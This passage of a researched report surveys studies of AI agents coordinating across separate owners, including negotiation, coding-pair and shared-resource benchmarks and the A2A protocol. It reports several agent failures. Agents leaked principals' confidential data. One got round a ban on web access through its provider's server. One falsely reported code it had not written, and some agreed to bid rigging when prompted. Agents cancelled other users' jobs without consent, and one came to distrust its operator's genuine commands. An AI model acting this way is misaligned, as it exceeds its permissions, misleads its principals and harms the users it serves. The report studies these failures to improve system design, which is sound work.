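Many of these failures were not visible in the final results. In the clearest example, a vendor's agent and a client's agent negotiated compensation in a dispute over poor service. Both filed the same settlement, for $24,000 in credits and a promise of 99.95% uptime. It passed all ten automatic checks, five for each side, including whether the amount was within each agent's authority and whether the settlement acknowledged the outage.

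During the negotiation, the vendor's agent had revealed its company's confidential finding about the cause of one of the incidents, to argue against paying a credit for it. None of the ten checks covered confidentiality. A separate review of the messages gave the vendor's agent 4 out of 10 for disclosure, where higher numbers appear to mean worse leaks. In a lease negotiation, a seller's agent that revealed its minimum price of $350,000 scored 9, and that deal also passed every check on the result.

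A single score for the joint outcome cannot show harm to only one of the principals. In the service dispute, the client was not harmed, and the vendor got a valid settlement but lost control of its confidential finding. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each agent separately on how well it followed its own principal's instructions.

The legal tasks had a different weakness, which was that graders awarded points for the contents of the lead's final document, so a long and competent memo scored well even if its author had ignored the other agents. One lead wrote a zoning memo without contacting its only peer, who held the text of the zoning rules, and scored 0.91 out of 1. In the market-share run where the specialist's assessment arrived too late, the memo scored 0.95. Replacing the lead agent changed the scores in these tasks, but replacing the specialists made no consistent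 difference.

A team could even earn a perfect score by breaking the rules. One team with no web access answered the World Cup question correctly because an agent discovered that its model provider's server, which it had to reach to run, would also search the web on request. Matching records were also weak evidence of a good deal. Of 175 valid contract agreements, 73 matched on both sides but missed gains that the two companies could have shared.

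### Coding agents with a common goal

Agents also lose track of each other when they want the same thing. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026), a study from Stanford University and SAP, tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each agent received one feature to add and could not see the other's assignment or code, but the two could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged each pair's code, and the pair succeeded only if the combined program passed the tests for both features. For comparison, one agent also wrote both features alone.

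The features were compatible, but in 77% of the tasks the reference solutions conflicted in the code, so the agents had to plan around each other. Working in pairs made every model worse:

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

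On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but pairs that could talk succeeded no more often than pairs that could not. Messages helped them avoid editing the same lines of code but were much less useful for agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the file correctly but never discussed the parameter values that both features depended on.

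Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand to find their causes. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly described its work and its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a case where one agent warned that a planned edit would cause a conflict, and the other replied with the exact line numbers where it would make that edit anyway. Broken commitments caused another 32%. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code contained no such check. Its partner had no access to the code, so it could not verify the report. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as unanswered questions.

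The researchers suspect that training is partly to blame. Models learn to be wary of claims they cannot verify, and a partner in a sealed workspace can offer little but such claims. This seems to conflict with the Salesforce study, in which agents believed their peers too easily. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that a coding agent can ignore its partner and keep working on its own branch, whereas the lead agent on a legal memo needs the content its peer supplies.

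The January results come from models that are now well out of date. In May, CooperBench (2026) reported that with GPT-5.5, a single agent succeeded on 56% of tasks and a pair on 51%. The gap was much smaller than in January, but these pairs could also exchange code through Git, a version-control system, so the newer model may not account for all of the improvement. Access to each other's code also created a new problem. In 32% of the tasks, the two agents submitted identical code, typically because each had copied the other's and they had ended up with only one of the two features.

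A team with a lead agent, a shared task list and a shared scratchpad reached 61%. On a sample of about 50 tasks, the developers tested the team with the task list and the scratchpad removed one at a time. The full team passed 31 of 50 tasks, compared with 20 of 48 without the task list and 15 of 46 without the scratchpad. The team kept its lead throughout, so the lead alone can't explain the benefit. The sample is small, but this is some of the most direct evidence that a common record improves joint work, at least for agents that share a goal and an operator.

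*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks tested for something the instructions did not clearly require. In one task, a setting was named "compress" in the instructions but "compression" in the test. Du and colleagues were promoting their own system for coordinating agents, and excluding these tasks raised its score. But the GPT-5.5 results were in the same order on the remaining 469 tasks as on the full set, with pairs at 59%, single agents at 66% and teams with a lead at 74%.

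They also compared the arrangements using one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 47 tasks. A single agent passed 26 and an ordinary pair passed 13, so the large gap was not limited to the January models. A pair using their system passed 28. The system combined a shared main version of the code, mutual review and rules that the software enforced, so the result doesn't show which of these caused the improvement.

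### Copies that drift apart

*Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* describes a home network where three agents, based on Claude, Gemini and GPT models, controlled lights, switches and sensors in daily use. The agents ran on separate machines and coordinated only through messages. They pasted copies of the task into these messages, and within minutes the copies began to differ. In the coding tasks, by contrast, each agent kept its own assignment unchanged.

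When an agent changed its copy, the other copies did not update automatically, and nothing alerted anyone to the difference. Records could differ even within a single agent. One agent took part in an experiment through the message network, but its session with its user had no record of the experiment.

The researchers then added a shared store that used Git to record who made each change and flag conflicting edits. They later assigned one agent to maintain it. This agent watched the messages and logged events and their outcomes, but could not control any device. Other agents could compare the version they had started from with the latest one to see whether theirs was out of date. The researchers reported that this approach worked for them, but did not measure how much it reduced the drift.

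They also found that suspicion can be as harmful as trust. After they sent forged messages over the network as a security test, the main agent began to distrust everything that arrived there, including genuine commands from its operator. The operator had to reach it through a separate Telegram channel to restore normal work. The agent had good reason to be careful, but the messages carried no signature it could use to tell real ones from forgeries.

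### Which failures come from separate ownership

One group ran all the devices in the home network, and the paired coding agents had a common goal, so separate ownership can't have caused their failures. Separate workspaces are enough to cause such failures, so agents in one company can just as easily miss a document in a colleague's folder, file too early, work from an old copy or believe a false report.

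Shekkizhar and colleagues compare their 20 failures with an earlier list, drawn from systems whose agents share a workspace and one directing program. They judge that five occur in both settings and six become worse when agents have different owners. Two change their meaning. Withholding information, for example, is a fault in a teammate but may be a duty for a negotiator. The other seven have no counterpart in the earlier list.

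Some of those seven failures do not depend on separate owners. The false "not provided" and the analyst that overlooked its own web access could both happen between two departments with separate files. The researchers count a failure as new if it requires separate principals, private state or sealed containers, and only the first of these is about ownership.

Other failures can occur only when agents have different principals, such as leaking a principal's minimum price to the other side or collusion between rival buyers. When the researchers' instructions encouraged collusion, some models agreed to hold back bids in almost every market, while others refused, in one case calling the plan bid rigging. Without that encouragement, none colluded. Competition for limited supplies raises further problems of this kind.

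A direct test would keep the task, files and models the same and change only whom the agents work for. None of these studies did that. The evolving-enterprise scenarios come closest. They compared central coordination with agents working across boundaries, and neither was consistently better, but the comparison changed both how the agents were organised and what each one held.

When a failure can occur whether or not the agents share an owner, ownership mainly affects how easily people can fix it, because one company can give its agents a shared folder, while two companies have to negotiate one. Separate ownership also makes the cause of a failure harder to establish. When an agent reports that it doesn't have a document, it may have failed to look or may be hiding the document on its principal's orders, and the message can be identical in both cases. Shekkizhar and colleagues could tell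 the difference because they had the logs from every container. A manager can check the same way when the agents are all their own, but a customer dealing with a supplier's agent normally sees only one side of the exchange.

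## Agents competing for the same resource, and what a shared report changes

Agents that work for different users often need the same scarce resource, such as computing time or a clinic appointment. Each can do a reasonable job for its own user while the group wastes much of the resource. A shared report prevents some of this waste, but it can also add to it, because agents that read the same report tend to make the same choice.

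### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a coordinator with teams in which each user has a separate agent, using the same sets of requests for both. It comes closer to directly testing the effect of separate principals than the studies of legal memos and code do. Some teams could exchange messages and others could not. The study covered five models and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, and most combinations ran at least 20 times. The table shows the results for two Claude models, with teams that could exchange messages.

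| Shared resource | Scenarios | Measure | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Team (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 25 | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Test machines before a software release | 3 | Value of the fixes released, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 24 | Urgent patients seen in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |
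| Group meal or trip | 25 | One user's special request honoured | 88% / 75% | 44% / 37% |

Silent teams did far worse on the computing budget, reaching 7% of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. They also rarely met the special request in a group order. But in the clinic, silence did little harm and sometimes helped.

### A budget that nobody managed

The computing budget was set in tokens, the units of text that providers use to measure model usage. In one scenario, four researchers had lined up jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but the night's budget was 100 million. The jobs started automatically. If they all ran at once, they slowed each other down and used up the budget without finishing, so the agents had to stop some of them.

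One researcher, Rosa, had a job that needed 90 million tokens, but she had told her agent it could wait until Friday. Another, Nadia, needed her 40 test runs for a launch review on Monday. The coordinator could see both requests. When the agents worked as a team instead, only Rosa's agent knew that she could wait, unless it told the others.

All the agents could open a dashboard that listed every job, its owner and the tokens spent so far, but not how much each job mattered. Silent teams had this dashboard too and scored 7% and 2%, which suggests that a shared view of the current state helps little if it leaves out the priorities.

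As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. In 96% of the runs with sixteen GPT-5.6 Terra agents, no agent tried to change a job in the last third of the night. Larger teams also scored lower, and their low scores were associated with late starts, few active agents and especially tokens spent on unfinished jobs.

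Other agents intervened too much. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, probably because it reduced demand. But the score measures value to the whole group, so a higher score may not matter to a user whose job was stopped.

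The researchers chose the value of each job themselves. When they tried other values that kept the jobs in the same order of importance, the coordinator still won in almost exactly the same scenarios.

### Whether missing information explains the gap

In the clinic, between 17 and 52 agents each handled one caller. The calendar was full, so an agent with an urgent patient had to take a slot from someone with a routine appointment and find that person another one. Paliskara and colleagues wrote two versions of each case to find out how much depended on getting the facts to the right agent.

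One patient, Dennis, takes the blood thinner warfarin and needs a blood test on the day he starts certain antibiotics. In the "assembled" version, he explains all this in one call. In the "scattered" version, he only asks to move next week's routine test. His daughter mentions the new antibiotic to a different agent more than an hour later, while calling about her own inhaler.

| Model | Assembled: coordinator | Assembled: team | Scattered: coordinator | Scattered: team |
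|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83% | 71% | 85% | 70% |
| Sonnet 5 | 89% | 85% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 93% | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90% | 90% | 70% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92% | 83% | 76% | 68% |

The effect of scattering the facts depended on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's team trailed the coordinator by 4 points when each patient gave all the facts in one call and by 36 when the facts were scattered, so most of its shortfall came from information that did not reach the right place. Opus 5's team scored almost the same in both versions, and it trailed the coordinator by 12 points even when the facts came in one call.

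The records of what each agent had seen support the same conclusion. In 80% of the scattered cases that Opus 5's team missed, some agent had every fact about the patient's urgency by the end of the run. The agent handling the patient had every fact when it last acted in 57% of the missed cases, not much below the 66% for all patients, including those who got their appointment. A missing fact may still have caused the miss in the other 43%. For Sonnet 5, the handling agent had every fact in 38% of missed cases and 60% of all cases, so missing information probably contributed more to the misses there.

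Opus 5's agents often knew that a patient was urgent and still would not move a routine appointment. In the scattered version, they booked 57% of the missed patients for a later day. Sonnet 5's agents offered 78% of their missed patients an alternative, such as a place on the waiting list or advice to go to the emergency department.

In the clinic, teams that could not exchange messages matched or beat teams that could, for every model except GPT-5.6 Terra. With Opus 5, the silent teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases and the messaging teams in 69.5%. With Qwen, the figures were 80.9% and 76.5%. Every agent could write notes on a patient's chart and see the shared calendar, and the silent teams had no other way to coordinate.

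Adding messages to a shared set of notes brought little benefit and sometimes made things worse, which fits the idea that a common record can replace much of the talking. The comparison doesn't measure how much the notes themselves helped, because the teams that could talk had them too. When the facts were scattered, silent teams with the notes still did worse than the coordinator for every model except Qwen.

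### Messages that arrive after the decision

In the group orders, information goes missing in a different way. In one scenario, four colleagues share a dinner order with a limit of $92. Darius has coeliac disease, but he asks in his notes that the group not spend its budget on certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two simple side dishes are enough. An order that respects this costs $91.90, which leaves an agent almost no room to be generous and buy him a certified dish anyway.

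In 94–99% of the completed runs, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order. The request entered that agent's context (the text the model works from) before the order in only 47–67% of them. A message became visible only when the recipient started its next turn, and an agent could order before then. Groups honoured the request in 56–68% of runs when the ordering agent had it in context before ordering, and in 19–36% when it did not.

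Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed orders with a software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the check, 73% of the failed runs succeeded with Opus 5 and 62% with Sonnet 5, compared with 46% and 30% when they were rerun unchanged. Letting only one lead agent check out worked no better than rerunning them unchanged, since the lead could also order too early.

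Written house rules required agents to wait until everyone had chosen and not to change another person's items without asking. These rules helped less than the software check seems to have. With them, the share of honoured requests rose from 44% to 58% with Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% with Sonnet 5, still well below the share with the coordinator. More than 90% of the harmful changes to other people's items still came before any message from the owner's agent.

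### What a coordinator changes besides the record

A coordinator sees every request and has the authority to weigh one user's request against another's, so its advantage cannot show what a common record would achieve by itself. In the computing budget case, any agent was technically able to cancel any job, but each team member had instructions from only one researcher. A cleaner experiment would show every request to every agent and leave each agent with its own principal.

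In the software release, four agents each had a fix to test and release before a deadline, but there was not enough machine time for all four. In the hardest scenario, teams achieved 65% of the best result with Opus 5 and 55% with Sonnet 5, while a coordinator achieved 79% with either model. The researchers then gave every agent the release manager's order of priority, without adding a lead. Opus 5 teams rose to 97%, but Sonnet 5 teams rose only to 67%.

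Sonnet 5 reached 95% when its agents also had a rule that the lowest-ranked fix must drop out immediately. Opus 5 fell back to 83% with the same rule. These variants ran at most five times per scenario, so some differences may be due to chance. The order of priority also came from a manager, so it gave the agents authority as well as information.

Leads had mixed results. On the computing budget, the researchers added a lead with no jobs of its own. Every version raised the score, by 13 to 57 percentage points, whether the lead had sole power to change jobs or could only advise. In teams of four and eight, a lead told to rank jobs strictly by value scored higher than the coordinator. That comparison is a little unfair, because the lead was told to put tokens where they did the most good, while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone. Paliskara and colleagues suspect that without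 a lead, no agent had taken responsibility for setting priorities.

In the hardest release scenario, adding a lead without guidance lowered the result from 65% to 38% with Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% with Sonnet 5. When the lead was given the manager's priorities and told to drop the lowest-ranked fix, the results were 95% and 96%, respectively. Appointing a lead was not enough, because someone still had to supply the priorities.

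In the clinic, new instructions alone raised success from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. The instructions required agents to book urgent patients for the same day instead of offering alternatives, to act on facts that came from another caller, and to make the booking before ending the call. Both teams did better than their coordinators, which had not received these instructions. The agents gained no new access to information, so this is good evidence that much of the shortfall came from not acting on what they had.

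All of these remedies need someone who can impose them. The clinic could instruct every agent at its desks, and the ordering platform could block a checkout. If the agents have no common employer or platform, their companies would first have to agree on who appoints the lead and whose priorities count.

### When a correct report sends everyone to the same server

A team might get the right information to every agent in time and still waste capacity. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari tested this with 16 agents and two simulated servers in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026). Each agent had one job to finish before a deadline. In every round, it could send the job to server A or B, or wait. Server A could process six jobs per round when healthy, and B could always process two. If too many jobs arrived at a server, a lottery decided which ones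 it accepted.

In a controlled test with Claude Haiku 5.5, server A was down at first and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as unavailable. When the agents were reminded that the report was old, none of them tried A. When the researchers then shared a correct record of one successful request to A, all nine agents that still had jobs chose it.

If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed in that round is

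C(m, b) = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

| Agents at A | Agents at B | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| 0 | 9 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

With all nine agents at A, the two places at B went unused. Any one agent would have done better to move, since it had a six-in-nine chance at A and would have been certain of success at B. But the agents had identical prompts and could not see one another's choices, so a reason for one to move was a reason for all nine. If all nine had moved, only two jobs would have finished.

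Choosing at random would work better. If each agent independently picks A with probability p, the expected number of completed jobs peaks at 7.40, when p is about 0.74. The average stays below eight because too many agents sometimes pick the same server.

None of the five models reached 7.40 after receiving the record. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead sent too many of its requests, two-thirds, to the smaller server and completed 4.9 jobs.

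Every model also fell short of 7.40 without the record, so the record did not create this problem. It raised Sol's result from 2.1 completed jobs to 6.0, because nearly all of Sol's agents had stayed at B without it. But when the researchers reduced A's capacity to three, the record lowered Luna's result from 4.7 jobs to 3.75, because it drew more agents to A when A could take fewer of them.

Crowding has a cost only when the popular server cannot finish the work in time. For n remaining jobs, capacities a and b, and h remaining rounds, the jobs lost when everyone chooses A are

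min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

This gives 8 − 6 = 2 in the main test, 6 − 6 = 0 with six jobs left, and 9 − 9 = 0 with nine jobs and two rounds. Haiku's results matched these predictions exactly. Companies could use the same calculation to decide whether they need to spread out their agents.

A shared report can also make agents switch back and forth between servers. In a test without failures, Ezaki and colleagues showed Luna's agents how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 first chose A. The ten that A rejected then all moved to B, which had been idle, and the eight that B rejected all moved back. All 12 groups did this. When the researchers hid the counts, most of the rejected agents tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

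Warning agents about crowding may not help if they all receive the same warning. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers in which a shared warning made agents crowd onto one road, although they would have gained by switching. In the server test, telling Haiku's agents that nine of them were still competing had no effect.

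Researchers have long studied this kind of situation as the El Farol problem, named after a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too crowded. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), the main lesson of that work is that groups use limited capacity well when their members follow different strategies, and that this matters more than how clever each member is. The paper also cites a finding that learning agents can sort themselves into those who always go and those who always stay at home.

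### Why different numbers helped two models

The agents crowded together because they had the same input, so Ezaki and colleagues tried varying the inputs. They added a random number between 0 and 1 to each prompt without telling the agents what to do with it. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each agent received a different one.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
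|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 jobs | 7.25 jobs |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 jobs | 5.50 jobs | 7.25 jobs |

Sol's agents seem to have used the number as a cue. In a related test, they never chose B when their number was below 0.7, but chose it in 44 of 66 cases when the number was 0.7 or more. This sends about a fifth of the agents to B, or roughly two out of nine, which happens to be what the servers needed. If all nine agents have the same number, either all of them tend to choose A or most tend to choose B.

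Both arrangements used the same 24 numbers the same number of times, and Sol's agents chose A almost equally often, in 160 and 158 of 216 decisions. The arrangements differed only in how the numbers were spread over the groups, so the improvement must have come from the differences between agents in the same group.

Other models did not respond this way. Haiku's agents still all chose A, Luna's hardly changed, and in another test Opus 5.5 refused a third of the requests that contained a number. An explicit rule was more dependable. Agents with a number below 0.22 had to choose B, and all others had to choose A. Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average.

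A looser version of the rule gave instructions only to agents with low numbers. In one test it lowered Luna's result from 6.25 jobs to 5.25, because many of the agents that were free to choose also went to B.

Even with a perfect rule, random numbers sometimes send too many or too few agents to B. Completing eight jobs every time requires assigning each agent a place. A coordinator that could see all the waiting jobs could make the assignments, and Ezaki and colleagues propose testing such a coordinator against a simple scheduling program.

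### Fixed priority rules in place of a record

Agents can also take different roles without a coordinator if their principals agree on the roles beforehand, as satellite operators have done. When two satellites are on course to pass dangerously close, usually only one needs to move. If both move, they may end up on a collision course again, and if each operator waits for the other, neither satellite moves. SpaceX's Starlink satellites steer themselves, so NASA's controllers may not know what one of them is about to do.

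In the *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* (2021), NASA and SpaceX agreed in advance that the Starlink satellite would move and NASA's spacecraft would keep to its planned course. NASA said in its announcement that this was to make sure the two "do not inadvertently maneuver into one another".

The operators then don't have to negotiate during each close approach. Unlike the generals in the coordinated attack problem, NASA and SpaceX made their plan before they needed it, when they had time to check that both sides understood it.

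With the rule, neither side needs a common record to know what the other intends to do, but both still need to know where the spacecraft are. Under the agreement, SpaceX sends its satellites' predicted paths to NASA and a US Air Force squadron at least three times a day. The squadron compares the paths to find close approaches, and NASA passes the results to SpaceX just as often.

The rule also has exceptions, which depend on messages. If a Starlink satellite has a fault or a launch goes wrong, NASA may have to move instead. When a satellite can no longer manoeuvre, SpaceX must report it as soon as practical. NASA must contact SpaceX if it needs to make a manoeuvre within 24 hours that nobody has checked for close approaches, and must try to give at least eight hours' notice of an emergency change. If a message about an exception is lost or late, both sides could still rely on a rule that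 no longer applies.

The agreement covers only these two operators, so it has no rule for a Starlink satellite that meets another company's satellite. It requires only "reasonable efforts" from each side, and either side can leave with 180 days' notice.

Fixed rules suit AI agents best when the same kind of conflict keeps coming up and the principals can list the roles in advance. The release manager's order of priority was one such rule. In the server test, with an agreement to send seven particular agents to A and two to B, the agents would complete all eight possible jobs, but only while those nine were the ones with work left. If the two agents assigned to B had already finished, B would be idle again.

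A priority rule also cannot help an agent that lacks a fact it needs. It would not have saved the bearings delivery, because the purchasing agent had the authority to change the booking but had not seen the truck's arrival time.

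## What should cross the boundary between two owners' agents

In the bearings delivery, the supplier's message about the new ready time was accurate and arrived at once, but the supplier didn't ask when the truck would come. Companies that cannot open each other's files have to ask such questions in their messages. The A2A protocol standardises how agents exchange messages and report progress but leaves most of the content to the companies.

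### How A2A works

Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), dates the final text of version 1.0 to 12 March 2026. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* still listed version 1.0 as the supported version on 2 November.

In A2A, one agent (the client) asks another (the remote agent) to do some work. The manufacturer's purchasing agent would be a client of both the supplier's sales agent and the carrier's scheduling agent.

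According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a remote agent advertises itself with an Agent Card, a file that clients can usually find at a fixed address on the website of the company that runs it. The card gives the agent's name, web address and accepted login methods, along with a plain description of each skill. The company can sign the card so that clients can check that it is from that company and that nobody has altered it, but a valid signature doesn't show that the agent can do what the card lists.

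The client starts with a message, which may contain text, files or structured data. The remote agent can answer a simple question directly. For longer work it creates a task with its own ID and reports the task's progress as one of nine states:

| Kind of state | States | Example from the bearings order |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Submitted, working | The supplier is packing the goods |
| Interrupted | Input required, authorisation required | The supplier needs a new collection time |
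| Finished | Completed, failed, cancelled, rejected | The supplier refuses the order |
| Unknown | Unspecified | |

The client can request the task's current state at any time, keep a connection open for updates, or give the remote agent an address to notify. It can also ask to cancel the task, but the request may fail.

The remote agent returns results as artifacts, which are documents or data attached to the task. Messages are for discussion, and the specification says they "MUST NOT be considered a reliable delivery mechanism for critical information". A client that loses its connection may miss some messages, and the remote agent decides which ones to keep in the task's history. So the supplier should attach a new ready time to the task as an artifact, not just mention it in a message.

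In A2A, the client never sees the remote agent's plans, memory or tools, which the specification calls "opaque execution". It also can't see the remote agent's dealings with others unless the remote agent grants it access. The purchasing agent's two tasks would be stored on two companies' servers, and nothing would link them by default. The supplier could let the carrier's agent read the order, since each company sets its own access rules, but A2A doesn't require this.

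### What a completed task proves

In the A2A specification, "completed" means that the task has finished successfully. The remote agent makes this judgement about its own work. A client that reads "completed" knows that the remote agent reported success and will accept no more messages about that task. The client doesn't know whether the work is correct, or whether anything has happened outside the software.

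If the sales agent marks the bearings order as completed, it may have accepted the order, packed the goods or loaded them onto a truck. A2A doesn't define which of these "completed" means. The timestamp shows when the agent recorded the status, which may be hours after the event. A task can even be completed without an artifact, because that field is optional.

The companies therefore have to agree on what evidence should come with the status. For the bearings, it could be a receipt for 400 pieces that the carrier's driver signs when collecting them. This is better evidence than the supplier's own report, because the supplier may be paid sooner if the order counts as complete. But the receipt wouldn't show that the bearings work, so the manufacturer might tie payment to an inspection at the factory.

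### One handoff, field by field

In a structured handoff, agents pass work to each other in a form with agreed fields, so that software can check whether anything is missing. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had used a form, the departure airport and cabin class would have been blank, and the booking agent would have asked for them.

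The supplier's message at 11:05 on Thursday could have used a form like this:

| Field | Content | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Send the truck's arrival time by 11:45, or reject the new ready time | A vague reply such as "Noted" |
| Meaning | "Ready" means that all 400 bearings are packed and at the loading dock, on Thursday at 17:00 warehouse time | Confusion with departure or delivery |
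| Provenance | Packing supervisor's estimate, entered at 11:02; replaces Wednesday's figure of 14:00 | Treating an estimate as certain, or using an old version |
| Authority | The sales agent may delay orders by up to four hours without a manager's approval | A promise that the supplier later disowns |
| Expiry | The supplier will keep a loading crew until 19:00 if the customer accepts by 12:00 | Acceptance of an offer that no longer stands |
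| Still pending | Repair of the packing line; customer's acceptance | Treating a proposal as settled |
| Not checked | When the truck will arrive; whether the delay endangers Friday's delivery | Assuming that the other side has checked |

The sales agent had no access to the carrier's schedule, but it could have told the purchasing agent that it hadn't checked on the truck and asked it to do so. The purchasing agent would then have gone to the tracking page.

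An agent can list only the gaps it recognises in an open-ended "not checked" field, so a fixed list of checks for each kind of change is probably more dependable. Agents may also invent a value to get past a compulsory field, so the arrival time should come with its source, such as the carrier's booking number. Long forms make invented values more likely, and somebody has to maintain every field.

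A2A can carry such a form as structured data or through an extension, a published set of extra fields with its own identifier. If the supplier marks the extension as required, its agent must return an error to any client that hasn't declared support for it. The supplier's agent can also change the task's state to "input required" to show that a question is still open. But A2A doesn't check whether the reply answers the question, so the supplier's own software has to reject a reply that contains no arrival time.

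### How "deadline" can mean two things

A complete form can still mislead if the two companies understand a field differently. This is called semantic divergence. Reid and colleagues give the example of "deadline", which can mean something different to each agent.

Suppose the bearings order contains the entry "deadline: Friday 06:00". The manufacturer means the time by which the goods must arrive at its factory, while the supplier's system treats a deadline as the latest time for dispatch. The drive takes ten hours, so the truck actually has to leave by

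Friday 06:00 − 10 hours = Thursday 20:00

A truck that leaves at 05:30 on Friday meets the supplier's deadline but arrives at 15:30, nine and a half hours after the line has stopped. A format check would not catch this, because it tests only whether the field contains a valid date and time.

Time zones can cause the same problem. A2A's own timestamps are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). If the factory is in Germany, 06:00 in winter is 05:00 UTC. An agent that copies "06:00" from the order and labels it UTC moves the deadline to 07:00 factory time, and the entry is still valid.

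Reid and colleagues recommend that both agents send a structured acknowledgement of the terms before they commit. This catches mismatched numbers, but both agents could send back "deadline: Friday 06:00" even if the supplier means the departure time and the manufacturer means the arrival time. It would be better for the manufacturer to ask for the latest time the truck can leave. The supplier would answer "Friday 06:00" where the manufacturer expected "Thursday 20:00", which would reveal the misunderstanding.

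The companies can also name fields after events, such as "latest arrival at factory", and define important words in their contract. Reid and colleagues suggest starting with terms such as "delivery", "place order" and "authorise payment". No contract can define every word, so the companies should first define those that trigger a payment or a shipment. Ambiguity can also help a dishonest party. Reid and colleagues note that a security taxonomy from OWASP, a software security organisation, treats semantic divergence as something an attacker could exploit.

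### Authority that goes out of date

An agent may understand the terms of a deal but no longer have the authority to accept them. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Technical problems stretch the negotiation over several days, during which the company realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its access-management system. Because the agent checked its limit only at the start, it closes a deal above $10,000. In practice, the company can then only turn to the marketplace's dispute process.

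The seller could not see the change. A2A requires a remote agent to authenticate every request, which identifies the requester but doesn't show whether the buyer's company has since cut the limit. Shekkizhar and colleagues also found agents acting on lapsed approvals, so the problem isn't limited to invented examples.

The most direct remedy is to check the limit again immediately before accepting the deal. Building this check into the payment software is safer than putting it in the agent's instructions, which the agent may not follow. The limit could still change in the short time between the check and the acceptance. The company can prevent this by having the system that stores the limit approve the deal and reserve the money in a single step. If that system is offline, the agent has to wait and may lose the deal.

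Another option is a permission that expires quickly unless the company renews it. With one-hour permissions, an old limit stays in force for at most an hour after a change, and for half an hour on average if changes come at random times. A three-day negotiation needs 72 permissions in a row. Expiry needs no message, so it works even when a notice withdrawing the permission would have been lost. It only requires the two sides' clocks to agree roughly.

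In a signed payment mandate, the company states what its agent may buy, the maximum price and the date the authority ends. The seller can verify the signature without access to the company's systems and can keep the mandate as evidence. But a mandate for $20,000 looks just as valid after the company has lowered the limit. Unless the company withdraws the mandate and the seller checks for withdrawals, the old mandate may even strengthen the seller's claim to the money.

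Suppose the agent tries to close a $15,000 deal two hours after the cut to $10,000:

| Method | Result | What the seller can verify | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check at the start | The deal goes through | Nothing | Any later change goes unnoticed |
| New check at commitment | The buyer's system blocks the deal | Nothing | The system must be available at that moment |
| One-hour permission | The renewed permission covers only $10,000 | The permission's limit and expiry, if the buyer shows it | Constant renewals |
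| One-week mandate for up to $20,000 | The deal goes through unless the seller checks for withdrawals | The signature, maximum and expiry | The seller learns the buyer's limit |

These methods work best together. The buyer's system can check the limit at the last moment, then sign a mandate for the exact price and terms that expires within minutes. The seller gets its evidence without learning how much more the buyer could have paid. For large purchases, Reid and colleagues also suggest human approval and a cooling-off period before the transaction clears. The seller must agree to the cooling-off period, because trying to cancel a completed A2A task returns an error.

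### Sharing enough without sharing everything

A helpful message can give away more than a spending limit. The manufacturer's agent might show how urgent the order is by explaining that the production line stops at 06:00. The supplier then knows roughly how much it could charge for an express delivery.

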